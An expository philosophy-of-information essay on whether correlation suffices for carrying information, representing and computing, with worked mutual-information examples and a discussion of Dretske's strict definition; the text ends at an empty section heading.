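# Correlational accounts of information, representation and computation in physical systems

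## Carrying information, representing and computing as three separate claims

On a correlational account of information, one physical system carries information about another when their states are correlated. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of a room because its reading varies with that temperature, whether or not anyone reads it. Some philosophers and neuroscientists use this idea to explain representation, or how a thought or signal can stand for something and misrepresent it. Others use it to explain what it is for a brain, or another system very unlike a laptop, to compute. That a system carries information, that it represents something and that it computes are three separate claims, and establishing one can leave the others unsettled. Many writers nevertheless treat "information processing" and "computation" as synonyms and assume that both involve representation.

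The US agency NOAA's *Tree Rings and Climate* (2023) explains that trees in Colorado grow more in wet years than in dry ones, so the thickness of a ring is a guide to how much rain and snow fell in the year it formed. The link is imperfect. *A 2.5° × 2.5° gridded drought/flood grades dataset for eastern China* includes a comparison of ring widths with summer rainfall, on a scale where 0 is no linear relation and 1 is a perfect one. The average was above 0.6 in the northern Rocky Mountains and 0.35 on the Great Plains and the southeastern coast. So the rings carry information about rainfall, more in some places than in others. It is less clear that they represent it. If insects strip a tree in a wet year and it lays down a thin ring, a scientist who infers a drought has made a mistake, but it is hard to see what mistake the tree has made. And no one supposes that the tree computes.

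A stomach's state carries information about what its owner ate and when, because its fullness and acidity depend on both. (This example excludes the nerves that run from the stomach wall.) Yet the philosopher Shagrir (2006) lists digestive systems with planetary systems and washing machines as things that do not compute. To explain why they don't, Shagrir (2022) argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that computing systems have semantic properties, meaning roughly that some of their states stand for things, and that stomachs, hurricanes and rocks have none.

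A slide rule, by contrast, represents and computes, but its setting need not correlate with anything in the world around it. Its scales mark each number at a distance proportional to the number's logarithm, so laying the length for 2 end to end with the length for 3 gives the length for 6. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, treats the slide rule as an analog computing device, which represents numbers by magnitudes instead of digits. An engineer can use it to multiply 2 by 3 without having two or three of anything in view. The setting does correlate with the engineer's choice, and the answer with the setting. Piccinini and Scarantino (2010), in *Computation vs. information processing*, grant that every deterministic computation has internal correlations of this kind, but deny that the states in a computation must carry information about the system's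 surroundings.

In a brain, all three claims look plausible at once, which may be why people run them together. Maley's example is the noctuid moth, which bats hunt by echolocation. The moth's hearing organ produces neural spikes, brief electrical pulses, at a rate that rises with the loudness of the sound. The moth steers away from a faint sound, but flies erratically or shuts its wings when the sound is loud. Maley holds that the spike rate not only correlates with loudness but also represents how close the bat is, and that the circuitry that turns it into commands to the wing muscles computes. A sceptic could accept the correlation and dispute the rest, since so far the spike rate varies with loudness just as the width of a tree ring varies with rain. Maley relies on the further fact that the moth's nervous system uses the spike rate to select what the moth does.

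Other cases also show that the three claims are distinct. A stopped clock still represents a time, and twice a day the right one, but nobody can learn the time from it, as Dretske observes in *The Metaphysics of Information*. A road sign represents something but computes nothing. Whether anything computes without representing is more contentious. Piccinini and Scarantino, in *Computation and information*, give the case of a computer that alphabetizes a list of meaningless words. The rule applies to the letters, and the process would run the same way if the words meant something. Maley would not call this physical computation. On that view, a person who moves uninterpreted symbols by a rule is not computing anything, and neither is a person who slides two sticks back and forth when their lengths stand for nothing. Both sides agree on what happens inside the machine but disagree about which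 definition of computation is worth having.

### Entropy and mutual information

Of the three claims, the one about carrying information has the most exact form. A state is the condition a system is in at a time, described by the values of chosen variables. Take a tank that is either High or Low, and a gauge whose needle reads the level correctly 90% of the time, whichever level it is. The level T is one variable and the reading N is another. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each value a variable can take, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Let the tank be High half the time and Low half the time. The joint probabilities of level and reading are then:

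| | Needle reads High | Needle reads Low |
|---|---|---|
| Tank is High | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tank is Low | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The conditional probability of a level given a reading is the joint probability of the two divided by the probability of the reading:

p(t | n) = p(t, n) / p(n)

When the needle reads High, the probability that the tank is High is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.9.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks:

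H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible values, and logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits. Two equally likely levels have an entropy of 1 bit, and a tank that is always High has an entropy of 0. The formula comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon 1948), which showed that, up to the choice of unit, no other formula satisfies three modest requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of options when all are equally likely, and equal the weighted sum of its values for the parts when a choice is split into two successive choices. Shannon did not rely heavily on this proof, and thought the real justification for the definitions was what they made it possible to show.

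Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the level that remains, on average, once the reading is known:

H(T | N) = −Σ p(t, n) log₂ p(t | n)

Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

I(T; N) = H(T) − H(T | N)

Given either reading of the tank gauge, one level has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

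A needle that is right nine times in ten carries only about half a bit, because an observer cannot tell which readings are wrong. Shannon made the same point with a channel that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles 1% of them. It transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the recipient's uncertainty about which digits are wrong removes 0.081 bits per digit. Counting correct digits is also a poor measure because a coin tossed at the receiving end would match about half the message while transmitting nothing.

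Mutual information therefore differs from accuracy. A needle wired backwards, so that it is wrong 90% of the time, carries the same 0.531 bits about the tank's level, and anyone who knew about the wiring could use it just as well. Mutual information is also symmetric. The tank's level carries 0.531 bits about the needle, though nobody would say that the tank represents the needle. Mutual information is zero only when the two variables are statistically independent.

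The definitions also imply that a system can compute without generating information. Shannon mentions a machine that calculates the successive digits of π. Its output involves no chance, so its entropy is zero and it generates no information in the technical sense, though it is as clear a case of computing as any. Piccinini and Scarantino extend the point to digital computation generally, where most steps are deterministic and a digit that was certain to appear resolves no uncertainty.

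### What Shannon's theory leaves out

In the engineering problem Shannon addressed, a source selects a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, noise disturbs the signal, and a receiver has to reconstruct the message. The designer does not know which message a user will pick, so the system has to handle all of them. The design therefore depends on the set of possible messages and how probable each one is. Shannon accepted that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to things or are correlated with them, but set this aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

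The results can seem odd to anyone who expects a message with more information to tell them more. Weaver warns in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message heavy with meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain equal amounts of information. Piccinini and Scarantino note that a jumble of typed symbols even carries more information than the word "avocado" if the jumble is less probable.

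The mathematics doesn't require the first variable to be a message, so the same sum works for a tank and a needle. But the 0.531 bits are an average over both readings, and the figure doesn't specify what the readings are about. A smoke alarm with the same four joint probabilities would have the same mutual information with fire. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, illustrates this with two pieces of family news, a grandmother's stroke and a daughter's wedding. One can average how much information the two messages carry but not what they say, so anyone who wants to get from correlation to meaning has to specify the content in some other way.

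### Two kinds of meaning

The English word "mean" covers two relations, which Grice (1957) separated in *Meaning* with a pair of examples. A speaker who says "Those spots mean measles" cannot add "but he hasn't got measles" without taking back the first remark. But a speaker who says "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" can add that the bus is not full, because the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural. Other tests separate the examples in the same way. What the bell means can be put in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), and somebody (the conductor) meant it or should have. Neither is true of the spots. Grice did not claim that every use of the word fits clearly into one of the two kinds.

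Only non-natural meaning can be false. If the patient turns out to have an allergy, the spots never meant measles, even though the doctor thought they did. If the bus is half empty, the three rings still meant that it was full, but what they meant was false. Piccinini and Scarantino apply the same distinction to information. Natural information is what a state indicates through a physical link to something else, as smoke indicates fire. Non-natural information can be false, and they treat it as roughly the same as representation. One utterance can carry Shannon, natural and non-natural information. "I have a toothache" carries Shannon information if a probabilistic process can model the choice of letters, and natural information if a law connects the speaker's producing it with having a toothache. It carries non-natural information because of what the words mean in English, even if the speaker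 is faking the toothache.

Sometimes the gauge's needle points to High when the tank is Low. If the reading is a natural sign in Grice's strict sense, it does not mean that the tank is High, because the tank isn't. If the reading is a representation, it does mean that the tank is High, and it is false. The figure of 0.531 bits is the same under either description. The choice between them is easy for a manufactured gauge, because somebody painted "High" on the dial and intended people to read it, but the moth has no such label to settle the question.

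### Why correlation looked like a foundation

Grice explains nonnatural meaning in terms of intentions. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. This account works for a bus conductor's signals, but it doesn't explain how minds with intentions arise in the first place, because an intention is already about something.

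Correlation is appealing because it is a relation between physical things that holds whether or not anyone notices it. Tracks in snow depend on the animal that made them, and a distant star's light depends on its chemistry, with or without a tracker or an astronomer. Dretske treated information as an "objective commodity" that existed before minds did, and suggested that minds were made out of it. Many cognitive scientists held the opposite view, that interpreters impose information on events that are meaningless in themselves. Dretske thought this got the order of explanation backwards, because an account that starts with interpreters cannot explain, without circularity, why some physical systems can interpret things and others cannot.

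A relation that needs no interpreter is very easy to find, and Piccinini and Scarantino, who are friendly to natural information, call it virtually ubiquitous. Correlation can also hold in the right direction without producing anything like a statement. Grice, objecting to an earlier causal theory, pointed out that people tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and that onlookers tend to draw that conclusion, but putting on the coat does not mean that one is going to a dance in the way a sentence would. People who otherwise follow Dretske also dispute whether information is objective. Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* keeps the idea that signals inform by changing probabilities, but measures the change against background data and drops the requirement of mind-independence.

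### The order of decisions

Correlation is at best one part of what makes a system carry information, represent or compute. It helps to settle the other questions in a fixed order, because each depends on the ones before it. For a gauge on a water tank, the first step is to choose which states to compare, such as the needle's position and the water level rather than the temperature of the casing. The second is to ask how strong the correlation is, and whether it is lawful or due to chance. Dretske requires a conditional probability of 1, so a needle that gives a probability of only 0.9 fails his test. The third is to ask what the reading is about, since it may correlate just as well with the pressure in a pipe, and what would make it wrong. The fourth is to ask whether anything uses the reading, such as a pump that starts when the needle drops. The last question is whether the process that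 runs from needle to pump is a computation, and whether the reasons for calling it one would apply equally to a stomach, a rock or any other physical system.

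## Choosing the states to compare and measuring their correlation

The figure of 0.531 bits for the tank gauge depends on four choices: which two systems to compare, how finely to describe their states, which population of cases supplies the probabilities, and which measure to apply to them. A different choice can change the figure or remove the correlation, even if the tank and the needle stay the same.

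### Where a system ends and how finely to describe it

*Relational Quantum Cosmology* (2015) uses a pencil as an example of two systems with information about each other. As long as the pencil is unbroken, its ends can occupy fewer joint positions than two separate objects could, so the position of each end carries information about the other. Someone who treats the pencil as a single object has no second system to correlate it with. The opposite mistake is to let the systems overlap. If an engineer counts the float in a tank's gauge as part of both the tank and the gauge, the two are certain to correlate, even if the gauge is broken.

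In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) deliberately leaves open which states to compare. On Shea's definition, an item a in state F carries correlational information about b being in state G when P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb), that is, when a being in F changes the probability that b is in G. The item can be a single flagpole, a class of things such as human faces, or a process.

How much information the visual cortex carries about a stimulus depends heavily on where the boundary is drawn, because that determines how many neurons are included. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, analysed recordings from the visual cortex of a mouse looking at striped patterns in 32 orientations. With all 32 equally likely, the uncertainty about the orientation is 5 bits. They estimated that 63 neurons were enough to halve this uncertainty, and that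 613 neurons brought the mutual information to within 1% of the full 5 bits.

The result also depends on how the states are grouped. Suppose the water level is equally likely to be in any quarter of the tank, and the needle shows without error whether it is in the upper or lower half. If the engineer describes the level as High or Low, there is 1 bit of uncertainty and the needle removes all of it, whereas a description in quarters has 2 bits of uncertainty, of which the needle removes one. If the engineer distinguishes only the middle two quarters from the outer two, the needle gives no information, because each half of the tank contains one middle quarter and one outer quarter. Merging states only discards distinctions, so it can never increase the mutual information, but a bad grouping can reduce it to zero.

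Sometimes the physical set-up favours one description. Rovelli (2013), in *Relative information at the foundation of physics*, accepts that quantities such as entropy and temperature depend on which large-scale variables a physicist chooses. But when one system acts on another, the effect often depends on only a few variables of the first, so those are the relevant ones. If a pump starts when the needle drops below half scale, only two states of the needle make a difference to the pump, even if a microscope could distinguish many more positions. Shea applies similar reasoning to neurons. The relative timing of two cells' firing might carry a good deal of information, but that information matters only if cells downstream can detect the timing. This reasoning helps only where something downstream responds to the states, so it doesn't help with a tree ring.

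### The population behind the probabilities

A single pair of states has no correlation. *Relative Information, Relative Facts* (2025) gives the standard definition, on which two variables are correlated if their joint distribution p(a, b) differs from the product p(a) p(b). Suppose we observe the tank and the needle only once, and both are High. The pair (High, High) then has probability 1, and so does each of its members. Since 1 = 1 × 1, the variables are independent and their mutual information is zero.

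An engineer may reply that the needle would have read Low if the tank had been Low. That is probably true, but it brings in other cases, even if only possible ones. This is why philosophers distinguish a type of event from its tokens, the individual occasions on which it happens. In *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, Stegmann reads Piccinini and Scarantino as saying that a particular ring of the doorbell carries information about a particular visitor because rings in general correlate with visitors in general.

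Which other cases to include can matter more than how good the instrument is. Take the same needle, right 90% of the time at either level, and attach it to a tank that is Low only 1% of the time. The probability that the needle reads Low is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108

Mutual information is symmetric, so it is easiest to work out from the needle's side:

I(T; N) = H(N) − H(N | T) = 0.494 − 0.469 = 0.025 bits

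The needle carried 0.531 bits when the tank was High half the time. It carries less now partly because there is much less to find out, since the level of a tank that is nearly always High has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, and partly because most Low readings are now wrong. A Low reading has a probability of 0.108, but only 0.009 of that comes from tanks that really are Low, so just one Low reading in twelve is correct.

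In Stegmann's example, footprints of a certain shape might raise the probability that quails live in a forest by 94%. If the forest also contained many pheasants with indistinguishable feet, the same footprints would raise it by only 54%, because pheasants could also have made them.

Whether such probabilities are physical facts or the investigator's choice is a matter of dispute. The case for physical facts is clearest where a law limits the combinations of states. Rovelli (2016), in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, takes a compass needle, each of whose two ends can be a north or a south pole. That makes four combinations on paper, but physics allows only two. Relative information compares the number of combinations there would be without the constraint to the number there are with it:

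log₂ (N_A × N_B / N_AB) = log₂ (2 × 2 / 2) = 1 bit

The calculation involves no observer, and *Relational Quantum Cosmology*, which uses the same definition, recommends it because there is "nothing mental or subjective about it". But counting alone misses the correlation in the tank gauge. If the needle is wrong one time in ten, all four combinations of level and reading are possible, so the formula gives log₂ (4 / 4) = 0. To recover the 0.531 bits, one has to weight the combinations by their probabilities, as Rovelli does when extending the definition to random variables. One must then specify which tanks the probabilities come from, and over what period.

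The philosopher Ruth Millikan once defended an account of natural information based on local correlations. Stegmann reports that Millikan stopped regarding natural information as an objective commodity because of persistent problems with reference classes (the populations from which the probabilities come). Millikan now treats natural information as an affordance, roughly an opportunity that the environment offers to a user.

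Shea takes a middle position, on which the basis of a correlation is independent of the organism but the strength that matters partly depends on it. A correlation can hold in many overlapping regions and be stronger in some than in others. Shea does not try to pick out one region as correct, but uses the strength of the correlation in the region where the organism operates. Shea also excludes populations that lump together cases with nothing in common. For example, a certain shade of green might be a sign of dangerous bacteria on meat and of a plant toxin on leaves. Green things would tend to be poisonous in a population that pooled the two, but experience with one would be a guide to the other only by accident.

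Shea's position fits the gauge well. Given the population, 0.025 bits is as much a fact about the needle and that tank as the tank's volume is. But the needle doesn't determine the population, so a claim about how many bits it carries is incomplete unless it specifies the population. An engineer who wants a figure for the gauge alone can use Shannon's channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs would give. For this gauge the capacity is 0.531 bits, about twenty times what the gauge carries in the tank that is nearly always High.

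### Dependence that a measure can miss

The simplest measure is how often two states occur together, but it can be misleading. In the tank that is Low 1% of the time, a needle stuck at High is right 99% of the time but carries no information, while the working needle is right only 90% of the time but carries a little.

Animals seem to be sensitive to this difference. Stegmann describes experiments in which the psychologist Robert Rescorla exposed rats to tones and electric shocks. When 40% of tones came with a shock and shocks never came without a tone, the rats learned the association as strongly as they could. They learned it almost as well when only 20% of tones came with a shock. But they hardly learned it when the probability of a shock was 20% both with and without the tone. Tone and shock coincided equally often in the two 20% conditions, but the tone changed the probability of a shock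 only in the condition where shocks never came without it.

Linear correlation, the usual statistic, does compare the cases where a state is present with those where it is absent. Its weakness is that it detects only a tendency for one variable to rise or fall steadily with the other. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Y be X squared. One could think of X as water below, at or above its normal level, and of Y as a warning light that comes on whenever the level is abnormal. The covariance, on which linear correlation depends, is

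E[XY] − E[X] E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 = 0

because the −1 and the 1 cancel. Yet X fixes Y completely. Y is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, which gives it an entropy of 0.918 bits, and once X is known there is no uncertainty left. The mutual information is therefore 0.918 bits. Only in special cases do the two measures move together. If both variables follow bell-shaped (jointly Gaussian) distributions, and ρ is their linear correlation, then the mutual information is −½ log₂ (1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 0.4 bits.

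Mutual information can also miss a dependence, if one calculates it for two variables when three are involved. Suppose that a sender combines a message bit with a random key bit by exclusive-or, a rule that gives 0 when the two bits match and 1 when they differ:

| Message | Key | Transmitted bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally likely, a transmitted 1 is as likely to come from a message of 0 as from a message of 1. The transmitted bit alone carries 0 bits about the message, and so does the key alone. Together they carry 1 bit, which is enough to determine the message. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither was related to the message. The result again depends partly on where the system's boundary is drawn, in this case on whether it includes the key.

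### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

Neuroscientists face all these choices when they claim that some pattern of brain activity represents a feature of the world. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for such claims into four kinds. Three are statistical. If s is the feature of interest, r is the neural response and c is any other feature that might be involved, then

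Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Invariance to c = 1 − I(c; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes, and specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature accounts for. Both can range from 0 to 1. The conditional mutual information I(c; r | s) is the average reduction in uncertainty about r from learning c when s is already known. A response is therefore invariant to c if c makes no further difference to it when the feature of interest is held fixed.

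Sensitivity and specificity have the same numerator but can differ widely. In the warning light example, the water level X accounts for all the variation in the light, so the light's specificity is 1. But when the light is on, it does not distinguish high water from low, so its sensitivity is 0.918 / 1.585, or 0.58.

Doctors also use "sensitivity" and "specificity" for the rates at which a test correctly identifies people with and without a disease. Both rates are 0.9 for the tank gauge wherever it is installed. As Pohl and colleagues define the terms, sensitivity falls from 0.53 in the evenly divided tank to 0.31 in the tank that is rarely Low. Specificity falls further, from 0.53 to 0.05, because almost all the needle's movement in the second tank is error. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on how often each stimulus occurs. They cite work on hearing in which the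 specificity of neural spikes was higher for naturally distributed sounds than for unnatural ones.

The fourth kind of evidence, functionality, is causal. A response is functional if later processes get their information about the feature from it. Correlation alone cannot establish this, because activity might spill over into a neighbouring region that plays no part in the task, and that region's activity would then correlate with both the stimulus and the behaviour. The best evidence comes from experiments that intervene on the neural activity itself.

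Confounding occurs when a third variable creates a misleading correlation. Pohl and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment in which a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while researchers search for a neural response that represents ripeness. In the variety they use, red apples tend to be ripe and green ones unripe, so a response that tracks only colour will seem to track ripeness.

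A hypothetical example shows how the measures reveal the mistake. Suppose half the apples are red, 90% of the red ones and 10% of the green ones are ripe, and the neurons fire for every red apple and no green one. The probabilities are the same as for the original tank gauge, so the response carries 0.531 bits about ripeness. But among apples of the same colour, the response is the same whether or not the apple is ripe, so with colour held fixed it carries 0 bits about ripeness. Its invariance to colour is also 0, because colour accounts for all the variation in the response that ripeness does not explain.

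Pohl and colleagues suggest using a variety of apple that can be green even when ripe, so that ripeness and colour vary independently. If every red apple in the sample were ripe and every green one unripe, no analysis of those apples could separate the two features, because holding colour fixed would leave no variation in ripeness to test. The method also does not help with features that nobody measured.

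Research on numerosity, the number of items in a collection, has run into the same difficulty. Monkeys have neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, whose firing rate depends on how many items the animal sees, and scans of people comparing numbers show related activity. Parietal damage or temporary disruption of the area impairs the handling of number. But eight dots in a picture often also cover more of the screen than four, or sit closer together. Experimenters therefore design stimuli in which number, item size and spacing vary as independently as possible.

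The results conflict. In some studies, the parietal response to number stayed the same when low-level visual features changed, and whether people saw or heard the items. In another, the number an area responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items. In a third, activity in overlapping areas depended on both the number and the size of the printed numeral. The sceptical interpretation is that these areas represent a general quantity that mixes number with size. Pohl and colleagues think the findings could be reconciled if the neurons carry a mixture by default and separate out number when the task requires it, but they do not regard the matter as settled.

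High sensitivity alone is poor evidence that a brain area contains a representation. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, mutual information can stay the same or fall along a causal chain but cannot rise, so an area late in the visual system that gets all its input from the retina cannot carry more information about faces or numbers than the retina does. Later areas tend to be more specific to complex features than the retina, and more invariant to details such as an object's orientation.

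### Estimating mutual information from samples

The calculations above take the probabilities as given. An experimenter has to estimate them from a limited number of observations, and this usually makes unrelated things look related. Suppose someone tosses two fair, unconnected coins together twice. The true mutual information between the coins is zero. But one time in four, each coin will land heads once and tails once. In that sample, either coin predicts the other perfectly, and the estimate is 1 bit. The rest of the time, at least one coin shows the same face twice, and the estimate is 0. The average estimate is 0.25 bits. Estimates computed this way cannot be negative, so no underestimates offset the overestimates.

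More data reduces this bias, but the amount needed can be enormous. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, explain that traditional methods need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (the separate quantities measured). These methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions, and an image has thousands, one for each pixel. Researchers often sort measurements into a few coarse bins so that each contains enough data, but binning introduces its own biases.

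Newer methods train a neural network to score how well a value of one variable goes with a value of the other, then estimate mutual information from the scores. With limited data, the network begins to overfit the sample, and the estimate rises above the true value without visible warning. Abdelaleem and colleagues also track the estimate on held-out data, where it rises and then collapses. They stop training when the held-out estimate peaks and report the estimate from the training data at that point.

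Whether this works depends on how many underlying quantities produce the dependence. In one test, each variable had 500 dimensions and the true mutual information was 4 bits. When all the dependence came from 10 underlying quantities, 256 samples were enough to recover the 4 bits. When it was spread over 100, about 100,000 samples recovered only part of the information, and the estimates were also unreliable when it was spread over 500. Each quantity then contributed too little for the network to distinguish it from noise.

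Since no estimator is accurate for every distribution, the three researchers recommend dividing the data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, to see how the estimate changes as the parts shrink. If the estimates follow a straight line, extending it gives an estimate for unlimited data. If they follow a curve, the researchers recommend reporting that the estimate has failed. They tried the procedure on 16,384 pairs of distorted images of handwritten digits, where the two images in a pair had only the digit in common. The procedure gave 3.13 bits, plus or minus 0.12, and the true value was about 3.3 bits.

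It is also common to underestimate a correlation. Many neuroscientists measure sensitivity by training a decoder, a statistical model that infers the stimulus from the neural response. Pohl and colleagues point out that a decoder's success sets only a lower limit on the information present. A decoder that can detect only straight-line relationships would find nothing in the example of X and its square. So if a decoder infers ripeness more accurately than colour, the difference may be due to the decoder rather than the brain.

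The estimates for mouse visual cortex also assume that, for any given stimulus, the neurons fire independently of one another. Li and colleagues made this assumption because N neurons that are each either active or silent have 2^N possible patterns, and one can measure the probability of each pattern directly only for about ten neurons. With the assumption, one needs to measure only how often each neuron fires for each stimulus, which for 613 neurons and 32 stimuli means 19,616 probabilities. The assumption predicted the correlations between neurons well when the mouse was looking at stripes, less well when it was looking at natural images, and poorly in the retina of a salamander. The method also misses any information that exists only in the combination of responses. For example, if one treated the key and the transmitted bit as two neurons and the message as the stimulus, it would give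 0 bits instead of the correct value of 1.

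## How strong and how lawful a correlation must be to count as information

The needle carries 0.531 bits about a tank that is High half the time and 0.025 bits about a tank that is Low 1% of the time. These figures don't determine whether a Low reading carries the information that the tank is Low, because the definition of mutual information sets no minimum amount for that. Philosophers have proposed standards that range from certainty backed by a law of nature to any change in probability at all. The tank that is rarely Low is a good test of these standards because a Low reading greatly raises the probability that the tank is Low, from 0.01 to 0.083, but High is still eleven times as likely.

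### Dretske's definition

The best-known strict standard comes from Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. For a receiver who already knows k, Dretske holds that a signal r carries the information that a source s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1

A signal carries the information that s is F only if s is certain to be F given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but not given what the receiver already knows alone. The second condition excludes information the receiver already has, so an engineer who has just seen that the tank is Low does not get that information from the gauge. The definition applies to a single reading, and the information it assigns can be stated in a sentence, such as "the tank is Low".

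One of Dretske's reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than, say, 0.9 is that a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction, which he found unacceptable. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and a control panel makes it 0.91 probable that the tank is Low and 0.91 probable that the inlet valve is shut. The panel would then carry both pieces of information. But the probability that both are true could be as low as 0.82, so the panel might not carry the information that the tank is Low and the valve is shut.

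Dretske also required a probability of 1 because he wanted to define knowledge as belief caused by information. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million does not know before the draw that it will lose, even though the probability of losing is 0.999999. If even that is not enough for knowledge, any threshold below 1 looks arbitrary.

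The remaining reason is what Dretske calls the xerox principle. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing from the original. Dretske argues that without this principle information could not flow, for instance from a tank through a float and a dial to somebody's eye.

A threshold below 1 breaks the principle, as a chain of gauges shows. Suppose a second gauge reads the first gauge instead of the tank, a third reads the second, and so on. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The second gauge agrees with the tank when both gauges are right or both are wrong, so its accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The accuracy of the nth gauge is (1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2. For a tank that is High half the time, this gives:

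| Position in the chain | Accuracy about the tank | Mutual information with the tank (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.008 |

With a threshold of 0.9, every gauge carries information about the one before it, but the second gauge carries none about the tank. With a threshold of 0.6, the same problem still arises, but not until the eighth gauge.

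In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes accepts that this happens but denies that it is a problem. Real copying introduces errors, and people expect a "decay of information" and allow for it. Suppes takes the same view of conjunctions, since we tend to doubt a conclusion more when it depends on more pieces of evidence. He seems right about the gauges. The mutual information in the table shrinks gradually, and the loss at the second gauge looks sudden only because a signal must either meet the threshold or fail it. The bag of balls is a better argument for Dretske, but only if information must be sufficient for knowledge.

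### Whether any signal meets the standard

Suppes's main objection is that hardly anything in science would carry information under this definition. Barry Loewer had illustrated it with a Geiger counter whose click makes it certain that a source has emitted an alpha ray, but real counting experiments are expected to produce some false alarms and misses. Dretske thought it obvious that an attendant who consults a boiler's pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes replied that the attendant could at most know the reading, because physicists have long recognised that some measurement errors cannot be eliminated. Scarantino calls this objection the Stringency Problem and extends it to animal signals, facial expressions and tracks in snow, none of which makes anything certain.

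Dretske replies that all talk of probability takes some things for granted. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere. If we counted every such possibility as noise, no instrument would convey any information, just as no room would be empty if we counted dust and air molecules as things in it. He therefore holds fixed the stable conditions in which an instrument works, which he calls channel conditions, and sets the probability of their failing at 0.

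This is a reasonable defence of a gauge whose spring has never failed, but it does not work for the 90% needle. Suppose all the needle's errors come from a float that sticks one time in ten. An engineer who treated a free float as a channel condition would get a conditional probability of 1. But any instrument would come out perfect by this method, because the method sets aside the faults the instrument actually has. The float sticks repeatedly during the period the probabilities describe, so its freedom to move is not a fixed condition.

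Dretske also cannot exclude a fault merely because it is rare. In one of his own examples, someone sees Jimmy come through the door but does not know that it is Jimmy, because it could have been his twin, Johnny, even though Johnny hardly ever comes home so early. Scarantino makes a similar point about a doorbell. Dretske's channel conditions include intact wires and no demon pressing the button, but children sometimes ring doorbells and run away, which is enough to keep the probability of a visitor below 1.

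Dretske admits that deciding what is stable enough to count as a channel condition is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, and argues that our concept of knowledge is arbitrary in the same way. But this still makes whether a gauge carries information depend on a choice that facts about the gauge don't determine, like the choice of population.

The other standard objection concerns k. As Jäger (2004) presents the theory, a person knows that s is F if the information that s is F causes or sustains their belief, while what information a signal carries depends on what the person already knows. The theory therefore defines knowledge and information in terms of each other. Dretske answers that one can eliminate k by applying the definition repeatedly. For example, a chess player who learns that a knight is not on one square can work out where it is if they already know that other pieces occupy the rest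 of the squares it could have moved to. That knowledge came from earlier signals, and tracing these back should eventually reach signals that require no prior knowledge.

Scarantino knows of no one who has worked this out in detail. The process also has to end in signals that make something certain without k, and such signals are very rare if the first objection is right.

### Laws of nature

Dretske's definition mentions only probabilities, but he did not mean observed frequencies. Suppose that, by coincidence, A dials B's number whenever C dials D's, so that D's phone rings whenever A makes a call. Dretske denies that the ringing carries information about A, because only chance connects the two. Similarly, a thermometer carries information about the room it is in but not about another room that happens to be equally warm, because its reading depends only on the first room's temperature.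 A second definition in the 1981 book, which Scarantino sets beside the first, omits k and explicitly requires that, given the signal, s be F by virtue of a law of nature or logic.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor also based a theory of mental content on laws that connect a property with the occurrence of a mental symbol. His laws need to hold only when other things are equal, so they allow occasional exceptions.

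Requiring an exceptionless law makes Dretske's standard even harder to meet. Piccinini and Scarantino point out that no law of nature guarantees that without a fire there would have been no smoke, so under this requirement smoke would carry no information about fire. Dretske later accepted any explanation, "lawful or otherwise", of why the correlation persists, but he still required the correlation to be perfect. In *Natural Information, Factivity and Nomicity*, Baker (2021) defends the view that natural information is lawful and always true, and argues that the case for dropping the truth requirement rests on confusing different problems.

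On either of Dretske's definitions, a Low reading from the 90% needle does not carry the information that the tank is Low, however often the tank is Low. The float may work entirely lawfully, but the reading leaves both levels possible. Dretske does allow that such a signal can carry the information that the source is *probably* in some state. Oddly, in the tank that is rarely Low, a Low reading would then carry the information that the tank is probably High, because the probability of High is still 0.917 after the reading, though it was higher before.

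### What would have happened otherwise

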